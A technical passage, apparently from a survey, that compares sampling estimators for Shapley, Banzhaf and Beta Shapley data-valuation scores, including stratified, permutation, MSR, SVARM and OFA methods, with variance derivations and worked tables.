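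The variance of sampling lift has Σ m_s a_s in place of the first term. Both estimators use two evaluations per draw, so comparing their variances compares the estimators at the same number of evaluations.

| Rule, four-player game | n Σ m_s² | Variance, sampling lift | Variance, WSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(4, 1) | 1.69 | 0.0149 | 0.1334 |
| Shapley | 1.00 | 0.0180 | 0.0180 |
| Banzhaf | 1.25 | 0.0106 | 0.0098 |
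| Beta(1, 4) | 1.69 | 0.0051 | 0.0008 |

WSL needs about nine times as many draws as sampling lift to reach the same accuracy for Beta(4, 1), but less than a sixth as many for Beta(1, 4). These two semi-values give coalition sizes the same weights in reverse order, so the spread of the weights alone can't explain the difference.

Sharing draws also helps when comparing two rules. The difference between two WSL estimates is a WSL estimate with size weights m_s − m′_s. For Beta(4, 1) minus Shapley in the four-player game, its variance is 0.0552 per draw. Splitting the same number of draws between two sampling lift runs gives 2 × (0.0149 + 0.0180) = 0.0658. So WSL estimates this difference more accurately, although it estimates the Beta(4, 1) score itself far less accurately.

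### The cost of reweighting

Suppose first that a_s has the same value a at every size. Sampling lift then has second moment a, and WSL has second moment a × n Σ m_s². Because the n size weights sum to 1, Σ m_s² is at least 1/n, with equality only when the weights are all equal. WSL therefore never has lower variance than sampling lift in this case, and it has higher variance for every rule except the Shapley value. Both variances subtract the same φ² from the second moment, so the ratio of WSL's variance to sampling lift's is at least as large as the ratio of their second moments.

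The factor n Σ m_s² has a simple limit for the Beta Shapley values. In a large game, n m_s is close to the density of the inclusion probability at w = s/n, so the sum approaches the integral of the squared density:

n Σ m_s² → B(2α−1, 2β−1) / B(α, β)².

For Beta(α, 1) this equals α²/(2α−1), which is 16/7 ≈ 2.29 for Beta(4, 1) and 256/31 ≈ 8.26 for Beta(16, 1). The limit is finite only if α and β are both above 1/2. Otherwise, the density rises so steeply at one end that the factor keeps growing with n.

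Three quarters of the coalitions WSL draws contain more than a quarter of the other players, but Beta(16, 1) gives such coalitions only about 1% of its weight. In data valuation, training also takes longest on these coalitions. For Beta(16, 1) with constant a_s, 10,000 WSL draws have the same second moment as about 1,200 sampling lift draws.

For the Banzhaf value, the factor grows without bound. The sum of squared binomial probabilities is C(2n−2, n−1)/4^(n−1), so n Σ m_s² grows like √(n/π), which is about 8 with 200 players and 56 with 10,000.

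Li and Yu reach a more pessimistic growth rate using Hoeffding's inequality. Let C be the largest importance weight. If |U| is at most 1, a weighted contribution lies between −2C and 2C, and one player's score needs

T ≥ (8C²/t²) log(2/δ)

draws for an error below t with probability at least 1 − δ. For the Banzhaf value C grows like √(2n/π), so the bound grows in proportion to n. Li and Yu acknowledge that it may not be tight.

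The variance formula confirms that it is loose. Since n m_s is never larger than C,

n Σ m_s² a_s ≤ C Σ m_s a_s.

The second moment of WSL is therefore at most C times that of sampling lift, however a_s varies with coalition size. For small errors, Bernstein's inequality gives a factor of C instead of the C² from Hoeffding's inequality. With ε and δ fixed, the number of evaluations sufficient to estimate the Banzhaf values of all n players is of order n^2.5 log n, compared with n³ log n from Hoeffding's inequality and n² log n for sampling lift.

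| Rule, 200 players | Largest importance weight C | C² | n Σ m_s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Beta(4, 1) | 3.9 | 15.5 | 2.27 |
| Banzhaf | 11.3 | 127 | 7.99 |
| Beta(16, 1) | 14.9 | 222 | 7.96 |
| Leave-one-out | 200 | 40,000 | 200 |

Leave-one-out is the worst case, because only one WSL draw in 200 has the right size and the rest get zero weight. For any rule with non-negative size weights, the importance weights are at most n.

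### The best distribution of sizes

To explain why WSL wins for Beta(1, 4), suppose an estimator draws size s with an arbitrary probability r_s and multiplies each contribution by m_s/r_s. Sampling lift has r_s = m_s, and WSL has r_s = 1/n. The variance of one draw is

Σ m_s² a_s / r_s − φ².

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is at least (Σ m_s √a_s)², with equality when r_s is proportional to m_s √a_s. The best estimator of this kind therefore draws a coalition size often if the target gives it a large weight or if marginal contributions to coalitions of that size tend to be large. Sampling lift accounts only for the target's weights, and WSL accounts for neither factor.

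Write A for Σ m_s √a_s and r*_s = m_s √a_s / A for the best probabilities. The variance for any other choice is

A² − φ² + A² Σ (r*_s − r_s)² / r_s.

The last term measures how far the chosen probabilities are from the best ones. It penalises drawing a size too rarely more than drawing it too often, because r_s is in the denominator.

In the four-player game, the best probabilities for Beta(4, 1) are 0.77, 0.19, 0.04 and 0.005 for sizes 0 to 3. Sampling lift uses 0.57, 0.29, 0.11 and 0.03, which are much closer to the best values than the 0.25 that WSL gives each size. For Beta(1, 4), the best probabilities are 0.125, 0.25, 0.3125 and 0.3125, which are nearly uniform because the growing size weights offset the shrinking contributions. Sampling lift draws the empty coalition only 3% of the time, which is far too rarely because its contribution is as large as 0.4.

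For Beta(1, 4), WSL averages the weighted contributions 0.046, 0.091, 0.114 and 0.114, which are close together. For Beta(4, 1), it averages 0.914, 0.229, 0.046 and 0.006, which are much more spread out. With the sampling probabilities that minimize variance, every weighted draw in this game would equal the exact score and the variance would be zero. That can't happen when contributions vary among coalitions of the same size or change sign, so in practice the minimum variance is positive.

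How often the ranking reverses in large games depends on how quickly contributions shrink. In the earlier model of diminishing returns, where contributions are c/(s+1), drawing sizes uniformly gives WSL zero variance for Beta(1, 2), because the size weights are 2(s+1)/(n(n+1)) and every weighted draw therefore equals 2c/(n+1). In the same model with 200 players, a single sampling lift draw has a standard deviation 1.4 times the score.

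Under the same model, sampling lift has about 6.4 times less variance than WSL for Beta(1, 4) in large games, and about 4.6 times less for Beta(4, 1) with 200 players. The faster contributions shrink with coalition size, the more a rule must favour larger coalitions for uniform sizes to be best. Kwon and Zou note that with a log-likelihood as the utility, contributions shrink roughly like 1/s², which would make uniform sizes nearly optimal for Beta(1, 3). But diminishing returns make WSL less suitable for rules with a large α, which they favour because small coalitions separate good data from bad more clearly.

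In practice a_s is unknown, but a short WSL run can estimate it because WSL draws every size equally often. If all players share one distribution of sizes, replacing a_s by its sum over the players minimises their total variance. Mixing the estimated probabilities with uniform ones is safer, since a size whose a_s is badly underestimated would otherwise get almost no draws. A 10% uniform share raises the second moment by at most 11% compared with using the estimated probabilities alone.

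For a known list of K rules, drawing coalition sizes from the average of the rules' size weights keeps every importance weight at or below K. With 200 players and three rules, Beta(16, 1), Beta(4, 1) and Shapley, the largest weight is at most 3, compared with 14.9 under WSL.

### Reweighting Banzhaf draws to the Shapley value

The reverse correction, from Banzhaf draws to the Shapley value, fails badly. If every other player joins with probability 1/2, each coalition has probability 1/2^(n−1), and the importance weight for the Shapley value is

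2^(n−1) / (n C(n−1, s)).

For the empty coalition, the weight is 2^(n−1)/n. With 24 players, that is 2^23/24, or about 350,000. Li and Yu print 2^24/24, twice what their formula gives, but the exponential growth is the same. In their comparison with 24 training images, this estimator's error rose suddenly, which they attribute to these huge weights.

The estimator is still unbiased, but when a_s is constant, its second moment is about 30,500 times that of sampling lift. A draw has about one chance in 8.4 million of being the empty coalition, so 10,000 draws for a player have about one chance in 840 of including it. In nearly every run, the estimate leaves out a coalition that has 1/24 of the weight in the Shapley value. If the empty coalition is drawn once, it adds 35 times its marginal contribution to the estimate.

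More draws eventually help, but a run that has missed the smallest and largest coalitions can still look stable by its standard error and Gelman–Rubin statistic.

### Weighting by size or by inclusion probability

Like sampling lift, WSL can draw a coalition by first drawing an inclusion probability w, here from the uniform distribution. Li and Yu describe this version, in which the importance weight still depends only on the size of the resulting coalition. Weighting the contribution instead by f(w), the density of the target distribution μ at the drawn w, also gives an unbiased estimator, but its variance is never lower than with the size-based weight and is usually higher.

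The reason is that many values of w can produce the same coalition. Given a coalition S of size s, the average of f(w) over the values of w that could have produced it is

∫ f(w) w^s (1−w)^(n−1−s) dw / ∫ w^s (1−w)^(n−1−s) dw = p_s × n C(n−1, s) = n m_s.

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The size weight is thus the conditional expectation of the density weight. Since Δ depends only on S, the law of total variance gives

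Var(f(w) Δ) = Var(n m_s Δ) + E[Δ² Var(f(w) | S)].

The last term is extra noise from w. It costs nothing to remove, because the program already knows the size of S.

In the four-player game, weighting by density raises the variance from 0.1334 to 0.1896 for Beta(4, 1) and from 0.0008 to 0.0094 for Beta(1, 4). The latter is worse than sampling lift, which has a variance of 0.0051. The difference shrinks in large games when f is smooth, since coalition size then almost determines w. A weighted Banzhaf value has no density to use, because μ puts all its mass on one point, but the size weights work as usual.

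Even with weighting by size, the number of draws at each size is random, and this randomness accounts for all the remaining variance of WSL in the four-player game.

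## Setting the number of samples for each coalition size

An estimator can remove the randomness in the number of draws per size by fixing those numbers in advance. It takes T_s marginal contributions to random coalitions of size s, averages them, and combines the averages with the known size weights:

φ̂ = Σ m_s × (average of the T_s contributions at size s).

This is stratified sampling, with each coalition size as one stratum. The estimate is unbiased if every size with a non-zero weight gets at least one draw. The software library shapiq includes a version for the Shapley value.

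### Variance between and within sizes

Write σ_s² for the variance of player i's marginal contributions at size s (the earlier v_s), with d_s as their mean. The variance of one sampling lift draw is then

σ² = Σ m_s σ_s² + Σ m_s (d_s − φ)².

The stratified estimator fixes the number of draws at each size, so the second sum disappears. The average at size s has variance σ_s²/T_s, the averages at different sizes are independent, and m_s multiplies each one, so

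Var(φ̂) = Σ m_s² σ_s² / T_s.

Setting T_s = m_s T gives each size the number of samples it would get on average under sampling lift. The variance is then Σ m_s σ_s² / T, which is the variance of sampling lift without its between-size part.

In the four-player game every σ_s is zero, so one draw at each size gives the exact score under any rule. Lowering the utility of the coalition {2, 3} from 0.6 to 0.45, with all other utilities unchanged, introduces some variance at size 2. Player 1 now adds 0.25 to {2, 3} but still adds 0.1 to {2, 4} and to {3, 4}. The mean at size 2 is 0.15, and the variance is (0.1² + 0.05² + 0.05²)/3 = 0.005. Player 1's Shapley value rises to 0.2. A sampling lift draw has variance 0.0175, of which 0.01625 is between sizes and only 0.00125 is within them.

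Most of this benefit is still available after a run has finished. If the run stored the sum of the contributions at each size, dividing each sum by the observed number of draws and weighting the results by m_s gives a stratified estimate from the same evaluations. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* describes the general form of this step, which replaces the observed frequency of each group with its known probability. However, a size with no draws is left out of the estimate. With ten sampling lift draws for the Shapley value in the four-player game, there is a 22% chance that at least one of the four sizes is missing.

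### Neyman allocation

For a fixed total T = Σ T_s, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(Σ m_s² σ_s² / T_s) × (Σ T_s) ≥ (Σ m_s σ_s)²,

with equality when T_s is proportional to m_s σ_s. This is Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, and its variance is (Σ m_s σ_s)²/T. The best probabilities for independent draws had √a_s, the root mean square contribution, in place of σ_s. Here a size with large but identical contributions needs only one draw.

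Write σ̄ for Σ m_s σ_s. The variance of a sampling lift draw then splits into three parts:

σ² = σ̄² + Σ m_s (σ_s − σ̄)² + Σ m_s (d_s − φ)².

Allocating draws in proportion to m_s removes the last part, and Neyman allocation removes the last two. The table gives the variance for player 1 in the altered game, multiplied by the number of draws T. The Neyman column does not count the single draw that each of the other three sizes still needs.

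| Rule | Sampling lift | T_s proportional to m_s | Equal T_s | Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(4, 1) | 0.0135 | 0.00057 | 0.00026 | 0.00007 |
| Shapley | 0.0175 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 | 0.00031 |
| Banzhaf | 0.0105 | 0.00188 | 0.00281 | 0.00070 |
| Beta(1, 4) | 0.0073 | 0.00143 | 0.00163 | 0.00041 |

O'Brien, El Gamal and Rajagopal (2014), in *Compensating Demand Response Participants Via Their Shapley Values*, compared three of these schemes on the problem of dividing penalties among electricity customers who promise to cut their use. They showed that, for the Shapley value, Neyman allocation is never worse than equal allocation, and equal allocation is never worse than random draws. The ratio of the variance under equal allocation to that under Neyman allocation is 1 plus the squared coefficient of variation of the σ_s (their variance divided by the square of their mean). They print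 the inverse of this ratio, which contradicts their ordering. With 200 players and σ_s proportional to 1/(s+1) at sizes 1 to 198, the ratio is about 5.3.

The second half of that ordering fails for other rules. If σ_s is the same at every size, equal allocation has n Σ m_s² times the variance of Neyman allocation, the same factor that applies to WSL when a_s is constant. For the Banzhaf value with 200 players, this factor is about 8. Sizes 78 to 121 carry 99.8% of the weight, but equal allocation puts 78% of its draws on the other sizes. It then does worse than plain sampling lift unless the between-size part of the variance is more than seven times the within-size part, which is unlikely when nearly all the weight is on such similar sizes. Equal allocation is best when m_s σ_s is the same at every size, so a low weight is harmless if the contributions at that size vary enough to make up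 for it. Beta(4, 1) in the table is an example, because all the variation is at size 2, which has only 11% of the weight.

Some descriptions of stratified sampling, including *Relation-Stratified Sampling for Shapley Values Estimation in Relational Databases* (2025), mention allocating samples in proportion to stratum size. If stratum size means the number of coalitions in the stratum, this allocation matches only the weights of the Banzhaf value. For the Shapley value, it would take too few samples from the small and large coalitions, which together carry as much weight as those in the middle.

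### Learning the spread from a pilot sample

Neyman allocation needs the σ_s, which are unknown in advance and are usually estimated from a pilot sample. *Improving polynomial estimation of the Shapley value by stratified random sampling* (2017), by Castro, Gómez, Molina and Tejada, reports that stratification with optimum allocation gives gains of around 30% on average and more than 80% in the best case. *Estimation of the Shapley Value of a Peer-to-Peer Energy Sharing Game* (2019), by Han, Morstyn and McCulloch, describes the procedure in two stages. The first spreads half of the draws evenly over all combinations of player and coalition size and computes a sample variance for each. The second distributes the other half according to those variances, and the final averages use the draws from both stages.

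Han and colleagues make the allocation proportional to the sample variances, but by the derivation above it should be proportional to the standard deviations. For the Shapley value, setting T_s proportional to σ_s² makes every term of Σ σ_s²/(n² T_s) equal, and if no σ_s is zero, the total is exactly the variance of equal allocation, so the pilot brings no reduction in variance. Their algorithm limits this problem by using the first-stage draws as a minimum for each size, but taking square roots of the sample variances is simpler and better.

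Han and colleagues' own addition to the method is more useful. When an even first stage assigns a size more draws than it has coalitions, they evaluate every coalition of that size and use the spare draws in the second stage. This can happen at small sizes, since there is only one coalition of size 0, and with 200 players there are 199 of size 1. Sizes 0 and n−1 are always worth computing exactly, because 2n+2 evaluations cover them for all players: the empty coalition, the full one, every single player, and every coalition that lacks one player. In the altered game, evaluating all three coalitions of size 2 gives player 1's exact mean at that size, whereas drawing with replacement can leave some error however many draws are made.

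The estimates of σ_s don't need to be precise. If each is within a factor of two of the truth, the variance is at most 56% above the minimum. The danger is that all the pilot draws at some size are equal, which makes the estimated σ_s zero. With two pilot draws at size 2 in the altered game, player 1's contributions are equal with probability 5/9. If the program then stops sampling that size, it usually keeps the value 0.1, while runs with unequal pilot draws continue sampling and approach the true value of 0.15. Even if those later draws are unlimited, the average over all runs is 0.139, so the estimate is biased as well as noisy. Ten pilot draws reduce the chance that all are equal to 1.7%. Requiring a minimum number of second-stage draws at every size gives further protection.

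O'Brien and colleagues replace the two stages with a gradual transition. They choose the coalition size for each sample from a mixture of the uniform distribution and one proportional to the current estimates of σ_s. The uniform distribution's weight starts at 1 and shrinks during the run. For a rule other than the Shapley value, the second distribution should be proportional to m_s σ_s.

All these schemes need many evaluations in large games. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) implements the 2017 method with a separate stratum for every player at every position, which makes 40,000 strata for 200 players. Estimating the variance in every stratum takes at least two draws each, or 80,000 draws in total, which require 160,000 evaluations if none are shared. With fewer evaluations, one can pool the estimates of σ_s over players, or group neighbouring sizes into bands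 and accept the between-size variance that remains inside each band.

A bound on the range of the contributions can also replace a pilot. *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* applies Hoeffding's inequality within each stratum to find the split that minimises the total error bound. If the contributions at size s span a range r_s, the bound for that size is proportional to m_s r_s/√T_s. The sum of these bounds is smallest when T_s is proportional to (m_s r_s)^(2/3), a flatter allocation than Neyman's. How well this allocation works depends on the accuracy of the assumed ranges.

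### Permutation sampling

The stratified estimator as described uses two utility evaluations for each marginal contribution. Castro, Gómez and Tejada (2009), in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling*, proposed a method that needs about half as many. It draws a random order of all n players and adds them one at a time, starting from the empty coalition. The change in utility when a player joins is that player's marginal contribution to those already present. The first order gives one contribution for each of the n players from n+1 evaluations. Later orders need only n−1 new evaluations, because every order starts at the empty coalition and ends at the full one, and the utilities of those two are already known.

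The saving comes from using each evaluation in between for two players. U(S) is the "after" value for the player who has just joined and the "before" value for the next, and no other player's estimate uses it. For the Shapley value, each contribution has the same variance as a sampling lift draw. For another semi-value, multiplying the contribution at size s by n m_s gives the same variance per draw as WSL with about half the evaluations.

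In every order of the players, the n marginal contributions sum to U(N) − U(∅), so Shapley estimates that average over sampled orders always have the correct total. Stratified estimates generally don't, and O'Brien and colleagues correct them by dividing the discrepancy among the players in proportion to the variance of each player's estimate. If the estimates are independent and have equal variances, this correction reduces the sum of their variances by only a fraction 1/n.

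Permutation sampling does not remove the between-size variance, because a player's position in each order is random. Averaging a player's contributions within each position afterwards would remove most of it, but with n players, each player occupies a given position only once every n orders on average. With 200 players, collecting ten contributions per size for each player takes about 2,000 orders, or 400,000 evaluations.

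### The weightedSHAP estimator

In *WeightedSHAP*, Kwon and Zou sample every coalition size equally often. For each player i, their estimator draws random orders of the other n−1 players. For each order, it starts with the empty coalition and adds the players one at a time, evaluating the utility with and without player i at every step, including the first. Each order therefore gives one marginal contribution at each of the n sizes. The estimator averages the contributions separately for each size and applies the weights m_s at the end, so the same samples can be used with any weights.

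That flexibility is the best argument for equal allocation. Kwon and Zou's stopping rule also treats all sizes alike. Sampling continues until the largest Gelman–Rubin statistic over all players and sizes falls below 1.005, so a size that hardly matters under the chosen weighting rule can prolong the run. But if the list of candidate weighting rules is fixed, setting T_s proportional to σ_s times the square root of the sum of the squared m_s over the candidates minimises the sum of their variances.

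A less obvious cost comes from the walk itself. The coalitions in one walk are nested, so their contributions are not independent, and the variance after T walks is

(1/T) [Σ m_s² σ_s² + 2 Σ m_s m_t Cov(Δ_s, Δ_t)],

where the second sum runs over all pairs of sizes s < t. Suppose player i has an exact copy among the other players, and adds c to any coalition without the copy and nothing to one with it. Once the copy joins the walk, every later contribution is zero. The Shapley estimate from one walk is c times the fraction of sizes reached before that point, and its variance is about c²/12 however many players there are. With 200 players, one independent draw at each size would have a variance about 100 times smaller, and even 200 plain sampling lift draws would have one 66 times smaller. Real data rarely contains so clean a case, but near-copies are common among both training examples and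 input features.

The walks also share few evaluations between players. Each player has a separate order, so only U(∅) and U(N) are common to all of them, apart from chance repeats. A full round for all players therefore takes about 2n² evaluations. The exchange of players described for sampling lift would halve this. A swap leaves the coalition's size unchanged, so n+1 evaluations give every player one contribution at size s. Drawing a fresh coalition at each size also removes the covariances. The only restriction is that all players share the same T_s, and the best T_s is then proportional to m_s times the square root of the sum of σ_s² over the players.

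None of these methods can update the estimates for all n players from a single evaluation of U. According to Li and Yu, this limit applies to any estimator built on sampled marginal contributions. Every player i has one marginal contribution that uses U(S), which is U(S) − U(S \ {i}) if i is in S and U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S) otherwise. Each of these n contributions needs a different second evaluation, so using U(S) to update every player this way takes n+1 evaluations.

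## Using each model evaluation for every player

An estimator can use one evaluation of U for all n players if it samples utilities instead of marginal contributions. The value U(S) enters every player's score, with a plus sign for players in the coalition S and a minus sign for the rest. This can cut the number of evaluations by a factor of n, but it can also make the estimate worse, because a small score is then computed from averages of much larger numbers.

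### A score as a signed sum of utilities

Splitting every marginal contribution into its two utilities and collecting the terms for each coalition gives

φ_i = Σ_(S with i) p_(s−1) U(S) − Σ_(S without i) p_s U(S).

Here s counts every player in S, including i if i is a member. Write ρ_i(S) for the signed weight, which is p_(s−1) for coalitions with i and −p_s for the others. The estimator draws S from a sampling law q on all 2^n coalitions, evaluates U(S) once, and records ρ_i(S) U(S) / q(S) for every player. The average of these records is unbiased if q(S) is positive wherever the weight is non-zero. Survey statisticians know this inverse-probability estimator as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. One draw has variance

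Σ ρ_i(S)² U(S)² / q(S) − φ_i².

The variance of sampling lift contains squared marginal contributions where this formula has squared utilities. If a model has an accuracy of 0.9 and one training image changes it by 0.001, the squared utility is 810,000 times the squared marginal contribution.

For the Banzhaf value with uniformly drawn coalitions, the recorded number is 2U(S) or −2U(S), so the variance is 4E[U²] − φ_i². Adding a constant c to every utility leaves all marginal contributions and scores unchanged, but it adds 4c² + 8cE[U] to the variance. In the four-player game, the average utility is 0.547 and the variance is 1.302. Adding 1 to every utility raises the variance to 9.68, and subtracting the average lowers it to 0.106.

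The self-normalised estimator averages U over the drawn coalitions that contain i and subtracts the average over those that don't. Any constant added to U cancels, so there is no need to know the best one. If V₁ and V₀ are the variances of U among coalitions with and without i, each average uses about T/2 of the T draws, so the estimator's variance is close to 2(V₁ + V₀)/T. Since 2(V₁ + V₀) = 4Var(U) − φ_i², this equals the variance with the best constant, which is 0.106/T in the four-player game.

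The same correction works for any grouping of the coalitions: weight the group averages of ρ_i(S)U(S)/q(S) by the known group probabilities π_k, as stratified sampling does for coalition sizes. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* gives the variance, to first order, as

(1/T) Σ π_k Var(ρ_i(S)U(S)/q(S) | group k),

so differences between the group means no longer contribute. A constant added to U cancels completely if ρ_i(S)/q(S) is the same for all coalitions in a group. For the Banzhaf value, two groups are enough. For most other values the weight also changes with coalition size, so the groups have to separate sizes as well.

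### Maximum sample reuse

In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia proposed estimating the Banzhaf value by the difference of two averages and called the idea maximum sample reuse (MSR). They set the estimate to zero if one of the two groups is empty. This happens with probability 2^(1−T) and is the only source of bias. For utilities between 0 and 1, they proved that O((n/ε²) log(n/δ)) evaluations give an (ε, δ)-approximation, a factor of n fewer than the bound for sampling lift. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply directly because the group sizes are random, so their proof first shows that each group is close to half the sample and then bounds the averages.

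To keep the largest single error below ε, MSR needs only O((1/ε²) log(n/δ)) evaluations. Wang and Jia also proved that any estimator of the Banzhaf value needs at least on the order of 1/ε evaluations to do this, so the two bounds differ by a factor of about 1/ε.

Li and Yu, in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values* (2023), pointed out that every weighted Banzhaf value with an inclusion probability strictly between 0 and 1 can be written as such a difference of two plain averages. This corrects Wang and Jia's statement that, among the values in use for data valuation, only the Banzhaf value can be written this way. Li and Yu include each player independently with that probability and obtain the same O(n log n) rate.

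It works for no other probabilistic value, and the proof is short. Suppose that coalitions come from some distribution D and that, for every utility and every player,

φ_i = E[U(S) | i in S] − E[U(S) | i not in S].

Let a_i be the probability that S contains i, which must lie strictly between 0 and 1 for both averages to exist. Matching the coefficients of U(S) gives D(S) = a_i p_(s−1) for each member i and D(S) = (1 − a_j) p_s for each non-member j. For sizes from 1 to n−1 there are players of both kinds, so

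a_i p_(s−1) = (1 − a_j) p_s.

If one of the weights is positive, its neighbours are too, so all of them are positive. The coalition of all players then gives D(N) = a_i p_(n−1) for every i, so all the a_i equal a single number a. The ratio p_s / p_(s−1) is therefore a/(1−a) at every size, and because the weights sum to 1, p_s = a^s (1−a)^(n−1−s). These are the weights of the weighted Banzhaf value with inclusion probability a.

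### Two sampling laws, multipliers and complement pairs

The proof assumes that both averages come from one distribution. In *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions*, Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues (2024) introduce SVARM, which alternates between two distributions, P⁺ for the average with the player and P⁻ for the average without. A coalition from P⁺ updates only its members' estimates, and a coalition from P⁻ updates only those of the players outside it. For the Shapley value, a coalition from P⁺ has s members with probability 1/(s H_n), where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, and a coalition from P⁻ leaves out s players with the same probability. Kolpaczki and colleagues prove that no other pair of distributions gives the right conditional probabilities.

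Li and Yu use the name ARM for the extension to any probabilistic value, where P⁺ is proportional to p_(s−1) and P⁻ to p_s. Reuse is only partial. With 200 players and the Shapley value, a coalition from P⁺ contains a given player with probability 1/H_n = 0.17, so an evaluation updates 34 players on average. After a warm-up of 2n evaluations, T more give a variance of at most

2H_n (σ₊² + σ₋²) / T,

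where σ₊² and σ₋² are the variances of U(S ∪ {i}) and U(S) when S follows the Shapley weights. If these stay bounded, the variance grows only with log n. For the Banzhaf value in a large game, P⁺ and P⁻ are nearly the same uniform law, and ARM ignores half of the updates it could make. Its variance is then twice that of MSR.

SHAP-IQ, by Fumagalli and colleagues, updates every player and pays for it with multipliers. It draws sizes from 1 to n−1 with probability proportional to 1/(s(n−s)). For the members of S it records

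2H_(n−1) (n−s) m_(s−1) [U(S) − U(∅)],

and for the other players −2H_(n−1) s m_s [U(S) − U(∅)]. The final estimate adds p_(n−1)[U(N) − U(∅)] to the average. This is the inverse-probability estimator after a shift by U(∅), which is rarely the best constant: for training data, U(∅) belongs to the worst model of all. For the Banzhaf value with 200 players, the multiplier at size 100 is about 66, while uniform sampling has a multiplier of 2.

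Another way to remove the constant is to evaluate a coalition S together with its complement Sᶜ. The members of S receive U(S) − U(Sᶜ), and the players in Sᶜ receive the same number with the opposite sign. For the Shapley value,

φ_i = Σ [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(N \ (S ∪ {i}))] / (n C(n−1, s)),

where the sum runs over coalitions S without i. To see this, note that N \ (S ∪ {i}) also leaves out i and has size n−1−s. As S runs over all coalitions, so does this one, and its weight is the same because the Shapley weights are symmetric about the middle size. The Banzhaf value and Beta(α, α) have this symmetry too, but Beta(4, 1) does not.

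Pairing a coalition S with its complement Sᶜ takes two evaluations, so the pair must halve the variance of a single evaluation to do as well as two independent ones. It does so if U(S) and U(Sᶜ) are positively correlated. In data valuation, a large coalition has a small complement, which makes the correlation negative unless the estimator compares coalitions of equal size. The complement estimator of Zhang and colleagues therefore keeps a separate average for each player and coalition size.

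The table multiplies the variance of one player's estimate by the total number of evaluations for all four players. It leaves out warm-ups and the complement estimator's grouping by size.

| Estimator, Banzhaf value in the four-player game | Variance × evaluations |
|---|---|
| Inverse-probability, uniform law | 1.302 |
| SHAP-IQ | 1.184 |
| ARM | 0.198 |
| Complement pairs | 0.174 |
| MSR | 0.106 |
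| Sampling lift | 0.085 |

Sampling lift has the lowest variance here, even though it uses each evaluation for only one player. With only four players, reusing evaluations across players helps little. Most of the remaining variance of MSR comes from differences in coalition size, and grouping coalitions by size can remove that part.

### Averages by player, membership and size

Let A_i(s) be the mean utility of all coalitions of size s that contain i, and B_i(s) the mean for those that leave i out. The signed sum then becomes

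φ_i = Σ m_(s−1) A_i(s) − Σ m_s B_i(s),

where the first sum runs over sizes 1 to n and the second over sizes 0 to n−1. Any coalition of size s supplies an observation of A_i(s) for each member and of B_i(s) for everyone else, so each evaluation updates every player.

Kolpaczki and colleagues used this form for the Shapley value in a second method, stratified SVARM. Li and Yu's One-Sample-Fits-All (OFA) framework extends it to all probabilistic values and leaves the sampling law open. It works as follows:

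1. Evaluate U on all coalitions of size 0, 1, n−1 and n. These 2n+2 evaluations give A_i(1), A_i(n−1), A_i(n), B_i(0), B_i(1) and B_i(n−1) exactly for every player.
2. Set all other averages and their counts to zero.
3. Draw a size s from 2 to n−2 with probability q_s, then a coalition S uniformly from all coalitions of that size.
4. Evaluate U(S). For each player in S, add it to the running average for A_i(s) and raise that count by one. For each player outside S, do the same for B_i(s).
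5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until T coalitions have been drawn.
6. For each rule of interest, insert its size weights and the averages into the formula for φ_i.

With 200 players, the program keeps 78,800 running averages. Changing from Beta(4, 1) to the Banzhaf value requires repeating only step 6. In the four-player game, only coalitions of size 2 are left to sample, and they all have the same utility, so the estimate is exact for every rule once each average has an observation.

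Li and Yu attribute the method's speed partly to the absence of multipliers above 1, since no size weight exceeds 1. This is only part of the explanation, because a rarely drawn size has few observations, and dividing by a small count inflates the noise just as a large importance weight does. Grouping removes the contribution of the average level of U at each size.

In practice, some groups stay empty. With 200 players and the general sampling law derived below, each draw has probability 0.00018 of being a coalition of size 2 that contains a given player. After 10,000 draws, about one player in six has no such coalition, so that player's average for size 2 stays at its initial value of zero. If pairs of images typically give an accuracy of 0.6, the player's Shapley estimate is too low by 0.6/200 = 0.003, which may well exceed the score itself. A simple fix is to use the average of all sampled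 coalitions of that size instead, of which there would be about 180. Stratified SVARM avoids the problem with a warm-up that gives every average one observation, but with 200 players the exact sizes and the warm-up together take 2,567 evaluations.

### How often to draw each size

After T draws, A_i(s) has about T q_s s/n observations and B_i(s) about T q_s (n−s)/n. If |U| is at most u, no group can have a variance above u², so the variance of each score is at most about u² D(m, q)/T, where

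D(m, q) = Σ (n/q_s) [m_(s−1)²/s + m_s²/(n−s)],

with s running from 2 to n−2. Li and Yu prove that

(4nu² D(m, q)/ε²) log(8n²/δ)

draws suffice for an (ε, δ)-approximation. If D stays bounded as n grows, the method needs O(n log n) evaluations.

The theorem also assumes that ε is at most γu√(2D), where γ is the smallest probability of any group. For the Shapley value with 200 players and u = 1, this requires ε below about 0.0007, much smaller than most applications need. Li and Yu can drop the assumption if the number of observations in every group is fixed in advance, which is hard to arrange for all players at once. *First-Order Efficiency* reaches a similar conclusion with random counts for one player's Shapley value, where the variance formula is accurate once T is of order n log n for OFA, or n (log n)² for stratified SVARM.

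To find a law that suits many rules, Li and Yu minimise the average of D over all possible size weights, treating every list of non-negative weights that sums to 1 as equally likely. Under this assumption the expected value of m_s² is 2/(n(n+1)) at every size. The quantity to minimise is then proportional to

Σ 1/(q_s s(n−s)),

and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the minimum at

q_s ∝ 1/√(s(n−s)).

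The average of D is then below 2π². Li and Yu call this version OFA-A and say it achieves O(n log n) for all probabilistic values on average. The average favors the method because randomly chosen weights rarely concentrate on a narrow range of sizes, as the Banzhaf value's weights do.

For one known target, the same inequality applied to D itself gives

q_s ∝ √(m_(s−1)²/s + m_s²/(n−s)).

This is OFA-S. The two laws coincide for the Shapley value. Neither accounts for how much the utility varies at each size, so using a pilot sample to estimate that variation, as in Neyman allocation, could improve on both.

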